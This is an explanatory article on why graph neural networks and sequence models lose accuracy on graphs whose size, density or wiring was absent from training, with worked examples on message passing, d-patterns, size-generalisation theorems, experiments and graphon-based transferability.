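# Why graph and sequence neural networks fail on unseen network topologies

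## Graphs, the models that learn from them, and what an unseen topology is

A graph is a set of objects and the links between them, and a graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use these models, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting, power systems and wireless networks. Recurrent networks and transformers, the sequence models best known for their use in language, can also take a graph if it is first written as a list of items.

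A graph's topology is its pattern of connections. An unseen topology is a wiring, density or size that did not occur in training. Both kinds of model often do well on new graphs from the same source as their training graphs, and worse on graphs with an unseen topology. The drop is a model's in-distribution score (on held-out graphs from the training source) minus its out-of-distribution score (on graphs from a different source). Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) found significant drops in *GOOD*, a benchmark of 11 datasets, though some of their test sets changed the properties of the nodes and not the wiring.

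### Nodes, edges and the adjacency matrix

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. Edges can have a direction or a weight, but the simplest kind has neither. The neighbours of a node are the nodes that share an edge with it, and its degree is the number of its neighbours. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the diameter of a graph is the largest such distance. Density is the share of all possible pairs of nodes that are joined by an edge.

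A four-node chain has the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. A four-node star with node 1 in the middle has the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. Both graphs have four nodes and three of the six possible edges, so their size and density are equal. The chain has degrees 1, 2, 2, 1 and diameter 3, while the star has degrees 3, 1, 1, 1 and diameter 2.

The adjacency matrix holds the same information as a grid of numbers, with a 1 where an edge joins the row's node to the column's node and a 0 elsewhere:

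```
chain          star
0 1 0 0        0 1 1 1
1 0 1 0        1 0 0 0
0 1 0 1        1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0        1 0 0 0
```

Each row sums to its node's degree. The nodes are numbered arbitrarily, and the possible numberings give 12 different matrices for the chain and 4 for the star. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026), the defining constraint on graph models is that renumbering the nodes must not change an answer about the whole graph, and that each node must keep its own answer.

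### One layer of message passing

Most graph neural networks meet that constraint through message passing, a scheme that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out as a common form for at least eight earlier models. Every node holds a state, a vector of numbers that starts out as the node's features. Each layer computes a message along every edge, adds up the messages that arrive at a node, and forms the node's new state from that sum and its old state. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, work with a simple version:

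h′(v) = σ( W₂ h(v) + Σ W₁ h(u) + b )

Here h(v) is the old state of node v, h′(v) is its new state, and the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. Training sets the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b. σ is a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After L layers, a node's state can depend on nodes up to L edges away.

Because the weights are the same at every node, a trained model can run on a graph of any size or shape, as Bahi points out. This doesn't guarantee that its output on that graph will be accurate.

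In a node-level task, the model gives one answer per node, such as the voltage at each junction of a power grid, and it can take these answers from the final node states. In a graph-level task, it gives one answer for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule blocks HIV replication, so it needs a readout, a step that turns all the node states into one vector. Yehudai and colleagues use the sum of the final states, optionally followed by an ordinary neural network.

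Suppose each node in the chain and the star has a single number as its state, starting at 1, and that σ is the ReLU, W₁ = W₂ = 1 and b = 0. Each node's new state is then one plus its degree.

| | Chain | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| States after one layer | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 2, 2 |
| Sum readout | 10 | 10 |
| States after a second, identical layer | 5, 8, 8, 5 | 10, 6, 6, 6 |
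| Sum readout | 26 | 28 |
| States after one layer with b = −3 instead | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum readout | 0 | 1 |

After one layer, the centre of the star has a state of 4, which no node in a chain of any length can have. The first pair of readouts still agrees, because the degrees in any graph add up to twice the number of edges. Yehudai and colleagues use this fact in a test task, counting edges. A layer that returns each node's degree, followed by a sum, gives twice the right count, so halving the sum is a simple solution that works on every graph.

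The setting with b = −3 shows how training can miss it. Suppose a network contains this unit among others and trains only on chains. The unit outputs zero on every training graph, so the training answers don't constrain the weight that multiplies it in the next layer. On the star the unit outputs 1, so the final answer depends on whatever value that weight happens to have. Yehudai and colleagues extend the idea from degrees to wider surroundings, which they describe using d-patterns.

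If the layer averaged over neighbours instead of adding them, every node in both graphs would have state 2 after the first layer, and all the states would stay equal to one another at any depth. The model could not distinguish the chain from the star unless the nodes started with different features.

### Giving a graph to a sequence model

A recurrent network processes a list of tokens one at a time and updates a running state as it goes. It can only take a graph as input once the graph is written as tokens, such as a list of edges, a set of paths, or sentences stating which node links to which. The same graph can be written in many ways. The three edges of the chain can come in six orders, and each edge can start from either end, which makes 48 lists even if the node numbers stay fixed. A message-passing network gives the same answer for all 48 by construction, whereas a sequence model has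 to learn from examples that they are equivalent.

A transformer updates all tokens in parallel through attention. Each token's new state is a weighted sum of the states of all tokens, including its own, and the weights come from a learned comparison of each pair. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, shows that this is the message-passing update on a complete graph, where an edge joins every pair of nodes. Restricting the sum to a node's real neighbours gives a graph attention network, a standard message-passing model.

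Once every pair of nodes is connected, though, the chain and the star become the same graph, with four nodes and all six edges. A transformer has to get the difference between them from the tokens themselves or from positional encodings, which are extra numbers on each node that describe its place in the graph. Graph transformers use such encodings, usually along with some local message passing.

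### Ways in which topology can shift

A topology shift is a difference in the distribution of graph structure between training and testing. With random-graph models, an experimenter can separate the kinds of shift by changing one property at a time, or show that this is impossible.

The Erdős–Rényi model G(n, p) has n nodes and joins each pair independently with probability p. The average degree is (n − 1)p, so with p = 0.2 it is 3.8 for 20 nodes and 7.8 for 40. Keeping it at 3.8 in the larger graph requires lowering p to about 0.1. In any graph, the average degree equals the density times n − 1, so a shift to more nodes also raises the average degree or lowers the density. Two experiments on "larger graphs" can therefore test different shifts. Changing p with n fixed shifts the density without changing the number of nodes.

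Preferential attachment grows a graph one node at a time. Each new node links to m existing nodes, chosen with probability proportional to their degree, so well-connected nodes gain more links and become hubs. The average degree settles near 2m as the graph grows, but the maximum degree keeps rising, as Yehudai and colleagues note, so large graphs tend to have larger hubs than small ones. They cite social networks, biological networks and internet links as data that the model captures.

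The stochastic block model is the natural tool for changing a graph's wiring while keeping its size fixed. It divides the nodes into groups and fixes an edge probability for each pair of groups. For example, two groups of ten nodes with probability 0.5 inside a group and 0.1 across groups have an average degree of 5.5. If every probability is changed to 0.29, the average degree is still about 5.5, but the two communities disappear. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) uses a block model in this way to rewire networks of text documents at their original density.

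*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) directly measured the effect of rewiring. It froze a trained graph neural network, then added a given proportion of random edges to each input graph and removed the same number, keeping the node and edge counts constant. Accuracy fell as the proportion grew. However, random rewiring can also destroy the part of a graph that determines the right answer, and in that case not all of the lost accuracy is due to a flaw in the model.

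The smallest shift is one edge added to or removed from a known network, as when a power line trips or a data link fails. Even this can change the structure a lot. Joining the two ends of the four-node chain turns it into a ring in which every node has degree 2, and deleting the chain's middle edge leaves two halves with no path between them. In a neural network of L layers like the one above, adding or removing an edge can alter only the states of nodes within L − 1 edges of that edge. The quantity to predict may change farther away, since power can reroute across much of a grid after a line outage.

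At the other extreme, the test network is entirely different, such as another city's roads or another company's network. Size, density and wiring then usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a drop in performance. Results also depend on what the model gets from the new network. A zero-shot test keeps the model's weights frozen and gives it no solved examples from that network, whereas fine-tuning continues training on such examples.

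Topology can also shift between training and test nodes within a single graph. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) considers a graph of three clusters in which the training nodes come from all three and the test nodes from only one. The test nodes have familiar surroundings, but in different proportions. If a model is instead trained on one cluster and tested on the other two, some of the surroundings may well be new.

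### Neighbouring problems

In a feature shift, the nodes' attributes change and the edges stay the same. For example, Gui and colleagues turn images of handwritten digits into graphs and colour them differently in training and testing. *Text Meets Topology* gives an example of the reverse, in which shoppers start to buy sustainable items together, so the links between products change but the product descriptions don't. The two kinds of shift are harder to separate in practice, because many models receive a node's degree as one of its features, so changing the edges also changes the features.

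An adversary can also alter edges. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, distinguishes generalisation (performance on unseen data or under the shifts that arise in ordinary use) from robustness (resilience to adversarial changes or random noise). The edit might be the same in both cases, such as one deleted edge, but an attacker looks for the edge whose loss most damages the prediction, while a storm brings down power lines regardless of their effect on the prediction. A model that performs poorly against the attacker can therefore still perform quite well on average over storms.

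Out-of-distribution detection is also a different task. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as recognising samples that deviate significantly from the training data. Even a perfect detector need not predict anything about the unfamiliar grids it flags. A model that had learned to count edges correctly would also be right on graphs that a detector should flag.

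### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let X be the input graph, including its features and adjacency matrix, and let Y be the correct answer. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes between training and testing, while P(Y | X), which describes how the answer depends on the input, stays the same. Training a model to count edges in chains and testing it on stars is a pure covariate shift, because the rule for counting edges doesn't change with the graphs. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes.

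For concept shift, Gui and colleagues use real molecules labeled by whether they inhibit HIV. They select molecules so that size is associated with one label in training, but the association is different in testing. A model that used size as a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data without solving the task in general, would then make mistakes in testing. The structure that determines the label has the same relationship to it in both sets, so a model that relied only on that structure could still be right. On these molecules, a training method called DIR compared well with its rivals under the concept shift in size but failed under the covariate shift in size, so the distinction matters in practice.

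Covariate shift and concept shift may not be cleanly separable on real data. Gui and colleagues concede that their type of concept shift inevitably changes P(X) as well. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that their scheme works properly only on synthetic graphs or with artificial features added, and it proposes splits that do not rely on the distinction.

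Covariate shift usually seems the better description for engineered networks. The same physical laws govern the old power grid and the new one, so a single function is correct for both, and the model fails because it learned a different one. This holds only if the input includes everything that affects the answer. If two grids have the same wiring but different line capacities, and the input omits the capacities, then the same X has two correct answers and part of the shift is in P(Y | X).

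## Neighbourhood patterns that training never showed

Many different functions can agree on every training graph and disagree on other graphs, so a low training error doesn't show which of them a network has learned. Yehudai and colleagues identified where these functions can disagree for message-passing networks. A network of a given depth can capture only limited information about a node's surroundings, which they call the node's d-pattern. If a pattern occurs in no training graph, the network's output on it can be anything without changing the training error.

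### What a network of d layers can distinguish

The definition is recursive. A node's 0-pattern is its starting feature. For larger d, its d-pattern consists of its own (d − 1)-pattern together with a count of each (d − 1)-pattern among its neighbours. If all nodes start with the same feature, the 1-pattern is just the degree, and the 2-pattern is the degree plus the degrees of the neighbours. For the four-node chain and the four-node star, this gives:

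| Node | 1-pattern | 2-pattern |
|---|---|---|
| End of the chain | degree 1 | degree 1; one neighbour of degree 2 |
| Middle of the chain | degree 2 | degree 2; neighbours of degree 1 and 2 |
| Leaf of the star | degree 1 | degree 1; one neighbour of degree 3 |
| Centre of the star | degree 3 | degree 3; three neighbours of degree 1 |

The end of the chain and the leaf of the star have the same 1-pattern, so no one-layer network can give them different outputs, though a two-layer network can. In general, a network with d message-passing layers gives equal outputs to nodes with equal d-patterns, whatever its weights.

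A d-pattern captures only part of a neighbourhood's structure. In both a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. All the nodes have the same d-pattern at every depth, so a message-passing network can't tell the ring from the triangles unless the nodes have different features.

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a converse result. For any finite list of d-patterns and any choice of output for each, some network with d + 2 layers produces exactly those outputs, although it may have to be very wide if d is large. The output on one pattern therefore does not constrain the output on another.

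### Theorems 5.1 and 5.2

Theorem 5.1 applies to tasks with one numerical answer per graph. It assumes that the training and test distributions each contain finitely many different graphs, that some network of depth d solves the task on all of them, and that every test graph has at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in the training distribution. Under these assumptions, there is a network of depth at most d + 3 that makes no error on the training distribution and an arbitrarily large error on every test graph.

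The proof starts from the network that solves the task and gives each node one extra output, which is 0 on every pattern that occurs in training and 1 on every pattern that doesn't. The readout sums these outputs, so it also counts the nodes with patterns absent from training. On training graphs this count is always 0, so the weight that multiplies it has no effect. On test graphs the count is at least 1, so a large enough weight makes the answer wrong. Collecting more graphs from the training source doesn't help, because the modified network is perfect on the whole training distribution.

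Theorem 5.2 covers tasks with one answer per node, and here the patterns only have to be rare in training. Let P₁(A) and P₂(A) be the shares of training and test nodes whose patterns belong to a set A. For any ε > 0, there is a network of depth at most d + 2 that gets less than a fraction ε of the training nodes wrong and a fraction Δ(ε) of the test nodes wrong, where

Δ(ε) = max P₂(A) over all sets A with P₁(A) < ε

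If a set of patterns covers 0.9% of the training nodes and 60% of the test nodes, a graph neural network can have an error of 0.9% in training and at least 60% in testing. Doubling the size of an Erdős–Rényi graph at a fixed edge probability p is an extreme case, because the average degree also doubles and, if the graphs are large, the training and test graphs almost certainly have no patterns in common.

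### Counting edges with one layer

Counting edges is easy enough to follow by hand. Suppose every node starts with state 1 and a single layer has no nonlinearity. A node's new state is then a + b × degree, where b is the weight on each neighbour and a is the node's own weight plus the constant term. For a graph with n nodes and |E| edges, whose degrees add up to 2|E|, a sum readout gives

output = a·n + 2b·|E|

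The choice a = 0, b = ½ is right on every graph. But if every training graph has 10 nodes and 15 edges, any of the infinitely many pairs (a, b) satisfying 10a + 30b = 15 fits the training data.

| a | b | 10 nodes, 15 edges | 20 nodes, 30 edges | 10 nodes, 45 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 15 | 30 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 |

The last column is the complete graph on 10 nodes. The model in the bottom row has learned to multiply the number of nodes by 1.5. It is correct on a graph twice the training size if the ratio of nodes to edges is unchanged, but badly wrong on a graph of the training size with more edges.

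Gradient descent does not favour the top row. Every step changes a and b in the proportion 10 to 30, so training ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. If training starts from zero, that solution is the middle row, which has the smallest a² + b². If it starts from a random point, the probability of landing exactly on the top row is zero. Training on graphs of many sizes makes no difference if they all have the same ratio of nodes to edges, but adding one graph with a different ratio helps. For example, a ring of 10 nodes and 10 edges adds the condition 10a + 20b = 10, and only a = 0, b = ½ satisfies both conditions.

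Yehudai and colleagues conclude that simple regularisation, meaning a penalty on large weights, won't fix the problem in general. The middle row supports this for a penalty on squared weights. They are perhaps too pessimistic about the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. By their own calculation, the correct solution has the smallest L1 norm whenever 2|E| > n, which holds for every connected graph with more than two nodes. However, they warn that networks with several nonlinear layers are harder to fix, and that variety in the training sizes is not enough for those networks.

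### Whether training reaches the bad solutions

Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 only prove that some weights fit the training data and fail elsewhere. Such weights nearly always exist when a network has more weights than training examples, but training often avoids them. If training avoided them here, the theorems would matter little.

Yehudai and colleagues tested this on tasks guaranteed to have a perfect solution. They gave a "teacher" network random weights, froze it, and used its outputs on Erdős–Rényi graphs as the correct answers. A "student" network with the same number of layers and twice the width trained on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes with edge probability p = 0.3. Its loss was effectively zero on held-out graphs of this kind, but grew as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes with p still at 0.3. When the researchers lowered p to keep the average degree constant, the student did much better on the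 large graphs.

In another test they fixed the test size at 100 nodes and varied p from 0.05 to 0.5. The loss was lowest at p = 0.15, where the average degree is about the same as in training. The difference can be enormous, as these average losses for three-layer networks on 100-node graphs show:

| Task | p = 0.3 (about twice the training degree) | p = 0.15 (about the training degree) |
|---|---|---|
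| Match the teacher, per graph | 18,000 | 0.04 |
| Match the teacher, per node | 3,500 | 0.02 |
| Count the edges | 1,800,000 | 5.1 |
| Give each node's degree | 348 | 0.0012 |

At p = 0.3 the standard deviation across runs is larger than the average in every row, so some runs must have failed much worse than others. Still, a network that can't count a node's neighbours has not learned the general rule.

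Deeper networks did worse under the shift. This fits the theory, since 2-patterns divide nodes into far more classes than degrees do, so more of the test patterns are new. In predicting the size of the largest clique (a set of nodes all joined to one another), going from one layer to three raised the loss by about a quarter on test graphs with roughly the same degree as the training graphs, and more than fivefold on test graphs with a higher degree.

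Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, studied a network with one linear layer on a task where the correct label depends only on the sum of the node features, so the network should ignore the edges. They proved that there are two graph distributions for which the network, even when trained by gradient descent on unlimited data from the first, has an error of at least one quarter on the second. The features and the labelling rule are the same in both, so the topology shift alone causes the error.

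Their analysis of regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same degree, explains how this happens. After training on graphs of degree r, the weight on the neighbours is r times the weight on the node itself, so a node of degree k contributes to the sum in proportion to 1 + rk. With r = 5, a node in the training graphs counts 26 times as much as an isolated node, and a hub with 99 neighbours counts 496 times as much. A network trained on 5-regular graphs scored 75.9% on stars, where the hub dominates the sum, and between 93.2% and 98.0% on preferential-attachment graphs, depending on their density.

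The same network scored 100% on 10-regular graphs, although no node in them has a pattern from training. Every node there has the same weight in the sum, 51 instead of 26, so the sum keeps its sign, and the label depends only on the sign. If the task had been to report the sum, the same network would have given almost twice the correct value. A pattern missing from training can therefore cause failure, but whether it does depends on the task as well as the graphs.

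### Seven real datasets

Yehudai and colleagues then used four datasets from molecular biology and three from social networks, each with two classes. They trained three-layer networks on the smallest 50% of the graphs, holding some back for validation, and tested on the largest 10%. Average accuracy was 70.0% on the held-back small graphs and 63.5% on the large ones. Accuracy fell by 7.3 to 15.4 points on five datasets but did not fall on Proteins or D&D.

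| Dataset | Small graphs (%) | Large graphs (%) | Drop (points) | Pattern distance | Larger class among the large graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 56.5 | 41.1 | 15.4 | 1.00 | 65.0 |
| NCI1 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 9.6 | 0.16 | 80.8 |
| NCI109 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 9.5 | 0.16 | 78.6 |
| Twitch | 69.7 | 60.5 | 9.2 | 1.00 | 58.1 |
| IMDB-Binary | 63.2 | 55.9 | 7.3 | 0.99 | 55.6 |
| Proteins | 75.4 | 76.0 | −0.6 | 0.48 | 90.2 |
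| D&D | 71.1 | 76.3 | −5.2 | 0.15 | 79.7 |

The pattern distance runs from 0, when small and large graphs have the same distribution of patterns, to 1, when they share none. It doesn't track the drops very well. NCI1 lost 9.6 points at a distance of 0.16, while Proteins lost nothing at 0.48. The measure is rough because it uses only the 20 most common 2-patterns in each group of graphs, whereas a three-layer network can also distinguish 3-patterns.

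Class balance is a bigger problem for attributing these drops to new patterns. In all seven datasets, the more common class among the small graphs is the less common one among the large graphs. In Proteins, one class makes up 42% of the small graphs and 90% of the large ones. Always guessing that class would score 90.2% on the large graphs, against 76.0% for the network. Guessing the large graphs' majority class beats the network on five of the seven datasets and averages 72.6%. The comparison is unfair because the guess requires knowing the majority class of the test set, but it shows how much class balance affects the scores. A classifier that is right on 80% of the class that dominates the large Proteins graphs and 72% of the other would score about 75% on the small graphs and about 79% on the large ones. The lack of a drop on Proteins is therefore weak evidence of size generalisation,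 and the drops elsewhere may come partly from the changed balance. The teacher–student experiments are better evidence for the theory.

For biological graphs, Navuluru and colleagues cite a rival account by Li and colleagues, which attributes the loss on graphs 2 to 10 times larger to changes in the graph's spectrum (the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes its connections). These changes come from features such as average cycle length. Navuluru and colleagues note that nobody has established this outside biology, and that it remains an open question which structural statistics control transfer between graphs. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. As the ring and the triangles show, a message-passing network can detect cycle length only through node features and the patterns that go with it, but the correct answer may well depend on cycle length.

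### Pretraining on pattern trees

If missing patterns cause the failure, showing the network the patterns of the large graphs should help, even without labels. Yehudai and colleagues designed a pretraining task for this. For each node, they build a tree with that node at the root. The root's children are the node's neighbours, their children are the neighbours' neighbours, and so on to depth d. The network learns to predict how many nodes with each feature appear at each level of the tree. The counts down to depth 2 are 1, 1 and 2 for the end of the four-node chain, and 1, 1 and 3 for a leaf of the star.

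These counts require no human labels, so the network can learn them from both small and large graphs. The experimenters then froze its message-passing layers and trained only the final part on the labelled small graphs. Average accuracy on the large graphs rose from 63.5% to 67.5%. Accuracy improved on six datasets, with the largest gain on Proteins (76.0% to 84.7%), and fell slightly on D&D. Other pretraining tasks, such as reconstructing hidden node features, lowered the average to between 57% and 60%, so exposure to large graphs alone isn't enough.

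The method needs the large graphs, or others like them, at training time, which is reasonable for an existing social network without labels but less useful for a network that nobody has built yet. It also failed on some of the simplest tasks. The loss stayed at about 1.9 million on edge counting with doubled degree, and results got worse on predicting each node's degree. Adding a single labelled large graph to ordinary training cut the edge-counting loss to 679. On eight molecular prediction tasks from a standard benchmark, the pretrained network averaged 70.9% and the ordinary one 71.9%.

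### Average degree and hubs

A full list of d-patterns is unwieldy, and a single number may predict failure nearly as well. Lee and Yoon (2022), in *Towards Better Generalization with Flexible Representation of Multi-Module Graph Neural Networks*, generated 3.6 million random graphs and placed them on a two-dimensional map according to six properties, including path length, clustering (how often a node's neighbours are joined to each other) and several measures of degree. They trained networks on graphs from one small region of the map and tested them on graphs from all over it. In the main task, each node was a two-valued variable that interacted with others, and the network had to compute the probability that it took a particular value.

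Accuracy was high along a band that crossed the map, and the graphs in the band had about the same average degree as the training graphs. If the networks had learned only about graphs like those in training, high accuracy would have been confined to a small patch around the training region. The band also appeared for other tasks and architectures. It appeared again when networks trained on 16-node graphs were tested on graphs of 36 and 100 nodes, so size seemed to matter little as long as the average degree stayed the same.

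This supports the pattern account but also suggests that it is too strict. Graphs with the same average degree can have many different 2-patterns, and the networks handled them. Under Theorem 5.1, if training stops at degree 10, degrees 11 and 1,000 are equally unseen, but in practice a network's output usually changes little between neighbouring degrees. A graded measure of shift would reflect this. The *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes one by Chuang and Jegelka, who compare the trees of neighbours from which a network computes its outputs and bound the error by how much these trees differ between training and testing.

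Training on varied graphs solves the problem for edge counting, but it does not always do so for other tasks. When Lee and Yoon trained one network on two groups of graphs with different average degrees, it did well along two bands, but less well within each band than a network trained on that group alone. The messages between nodes became larger and more variable, which they suspect made training harder. They propose handling this with a network that has several update functions. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for size. Shifting a fixed training budget towards larger graphs reduced the error on graphs of 2,048 nodes, a size absent from training, but increased it on the smaller sizes.

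A shift in average degree can't explain every drop. Lee and Yoon checked the real benchmarks they used, including GOOD, and found a clear shift only in CLRS, a benchmark of classical algorithms.

Recent experiments mostly fit the degree account, though few isolate the effect of degree. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network to divide a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The training graphs had 100 nodes and p = 0.1. The gap to the best solution was 0.60% at that size, 2.5% at 150 nodes and 4.1% at 200. Because p stayed fixed, the average degree rose from about 10 to about 20, so the result doesn't separate the effect of degree from that of size.

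The kind of task matters too. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes did only about 2% worse at assigning nodes to communities in graphs of up to 700 nodes. GIN, a standard message-passing network, counted triangles well at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs. Message passing can't detect triangles in general, so GIN had probably learned to estimate their number from node degrees or other correlated features, and such an estimate may not be accurate at other sizes.

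*Going with the Flow* (2025) trains networks to approximate Banzhaf values, which measure how much each participant in a game contributes to the groups it could join. As expected, error grew with the difference in size between training and test graphs. But transfer between sizes was best on complete graphs, where every node's degree changes with the size of the graph. This is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on degree. Complete graphs are regular, so this may be another case of the effect Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found, where all nodes shift together and the errors partly cancel.

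*When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* gives the most detailed explanation of when node degrees unseen in training increase error. Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026) trained neural networks on 64-node graphs to learn how quantities at the nodes change over time, such as how an infection spreads or how genes regulate one another, and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192 nodes. When nodes had similar degrees, error barely grew with graph size for any of the five simulated systems. When a few hubs had very many neighbours, error grew noticeably for most systems but stayed low for the epidemic model.

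The reason is that in the models of gene regulation, neuronal activity and population dynamics, a node's state grows with its degree. Larger graphs have larger hubs, whose states reach values that never occurred in training. In the epidemic model, hub states stay within the training range even when a hub's neighbourhood pattern is new. When graph size was held fixed, neural networks trained on graphs with moderately uneven degrees did as well or better on those with more even degrees, and worse on those with more uneven degrees.

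### Ruling the bad solutions out

The network in the proof of Theorem 5.1 needs extra weights to detect absent patterns, so a penalty on the number of weights would discourage it. For one task, such a penalty is enough to guarantee extrapolation. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths from a source. At each step, the algorithm adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the edge connecting it to the node. The node's new distance is the smallest of these totals, or its current distance if that is smaller. The paper's network also takes a minimum over neighbours instead of a sum, so its output doesn't grow just because a node has many neighbours. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) had already suggested that networks extrapolate better when the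 architecture contains the nonlinearity that the task needs.

One proof uses a loss that penalises every nonzero weight and a handful of small training graphs, nearly all of them chains. A network can carry out K steps of the algorithm exactly with a certain number of nonzero weights, and no network with fewer can fit these graphs. Any network whose penalised loss is close enough to the minimum must therefore carry out the algorithm, up to a small relative error, on graphs of any size and topology. A network that has zero training error but uses extra nonzero weights for patterns absent from the training graphs doesn't reach that minimum.

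Gradient descent can't directly minimize a count of nonzero weights, so the experiments used the L1 penalty instead. On a test set that included short cycles, random graphs and complete graphs of up to 200 nodes, the error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The gap was smaller on sparse random graphs of 100 to 1,000 nodes, where the errors were about 0.004 with the penalty and 0.02 without it. But when the experimenters ran each network three times in a row to cover longer paths, the error without the penalty rose to between 0.06 and 0.10, while the error with it stayed at or below about 0.004.

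*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to other algorithms, including minimum spanning trees and some forms of dynamic programming. The result requires a measure of distance under which a finite set of training graphs comes close to every possible input, whatever its size. It also requires a limit on how fast the correct answer changes with distance, and a penalty that holds the network to the same limit. The network is nearly right on the training input closest to any test input, and neither its output nor the correct answer can change much between the two, so it is also nearly right on a test input whose patterns are new but close enough to familiar ones.

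The theorem's conditions are demanding, because someone has to choose training graphs that cover the whole space of inputs and know in advance how fast the correct answer can change. Some tasks can't meet them. If a finite set of graphs comes close to every input and the answer changes only at a limited rate, the answer can't grow without bound. The number of edges does grow without bound, so the theorem gives no guarantee for counting edges on graphs of every size, even though a one-layer network with a = 0 and b = ½ counts them perfectly.

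## When a model carries over to graphs of other sizes

Some networks, with their weights fixed, give almost the same output on a small graph and on a much larger one of the same kind. Researchers call this transferability. *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes it from size generalisation, which means learning on small graphs and predicting well on larger ones. A network that outputs 7 on every graph is perfectly transferable but does not generalise, because 7 is nearly always the wrong answer.

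### Graphons

To compare graphs of different sizes, most of the theory treats them as samples from the same graphon. A graphon is a symmetric function W(u, v) with values between 0 and 1, where u and v are positions between 0 and 1. To sample a graph with n nodes, each node is given a random position, and each pair of nodes, at positions u and v, is joined with probability W(u, v). A constant W gives the Erdős–Rényi model, and a W that is constant on rectangular blocks gives a stochastic block model.

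Graphs drawn from one graphon become more alike as they grow. Take any small graph, such as a triangle, and place its nodes at random in the large graph. The share of placements that preserve all its edges tends to a limit, which W determines. Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graphon Neural Networks and the Transferability of Graph Neural Networks*, use this as their definition of convergence. They proved that if a network with fixed weights runs on two graphs of n₁ and n₂ nodes from the same graphon, the difference between its outputs is at most of order

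n₁^(−1/2) + n₂^(−1/2)

The limiting network replaces the sum over neighbours with an integral over positions. This integral is an average, so the finite network has to divide its sums by the number of nodes, n. Suppose every node has state 1 in an Erdős–Rényi graph with edge probability 0.5. The sum over a node's neighbours is about 50 in a graph of 100 nodes and about 5,000 in a graph of 10,000. Dividing by n gives about 0.5 in both, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the small graph and 0.005 in the large one.

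The theorem requires the network to respond almost identically to the parts of the wiring that correspond to small eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, so safer transfer reduces what the network can distinguish. It covers only graphs with evenly spaced positions and edge weights W(u, v), not graphs with random edges. It also requires W to change gradually, which rules out block models, although Ruiz and colleagues illustrate their method with one. Later work loosened these conditions. *Transferability of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives a convergence result for graph filters on any sequence of graphs that converges to a graphon, and *Transferability of Graph Neural Networks using Graphon and Sampling Theories* (2023) treats random and evenly spaced samples as one family.

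### Which inputs count as equivalent

Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, give a more general account, which also applies to sets and point clouds. It starts with a rule that says when a small input and a large one count as the same object. Two natural rules are duplication, which repeats every element equally often, and zero-padding, which adds zeros. Applied to the list (1, 3), they give:

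| | (1, 3) | Duplicated: (1, 1, 3, 3) | Padded: (1, 3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A function is compatible with a rule if it always gives the same output on inputs that are equivalent under the rule. The mean is compatible with duplication, and the sum is compatible with padding. The maximum is compatible with duplication but not with padding in general, because padding (−1, −3) with a zero raises the maximum from −1 to 0.

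Neither rule is right for every task. Duplicating each node of the four-node chain, along with its links, gives 8 nodes and raises the number of edges from 3 to 12, but the average entry of the adjacency matrix stays at 0.375. Adding four isolated nodes instead keeps the 3 edges but lowers the average entry to about 0.09. A network that counts edges therefore needs sums, and one that estimates how densely a graph is connected needs averages.

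In the teacher–student experiments of Yehudai and colleagues, the graphs of 40 to 150 nodes with p = 0.3 all come from one graphon, the constant 0.3, yet the student still failed on the large ones. Both teacher and student summed the states of neighbouring nodes, so the correct answers changed with graph size. A student that divided its sums by n would have given stable but wrong outputs.

### Continuity in the limit space

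Compatibility places inputs of all sizes in one space, where equivalent inputs are the same point. Levin and colleagues define a distance on this space and add the limits of convergent sequences. For graphs enlarged by duplicating nodes, these limits are graphons. A network is transferable if it extends to a continuous function on the space with these limits included. If the function is also Lipschitz with constant L, its outputs on two inputs of any sizes differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

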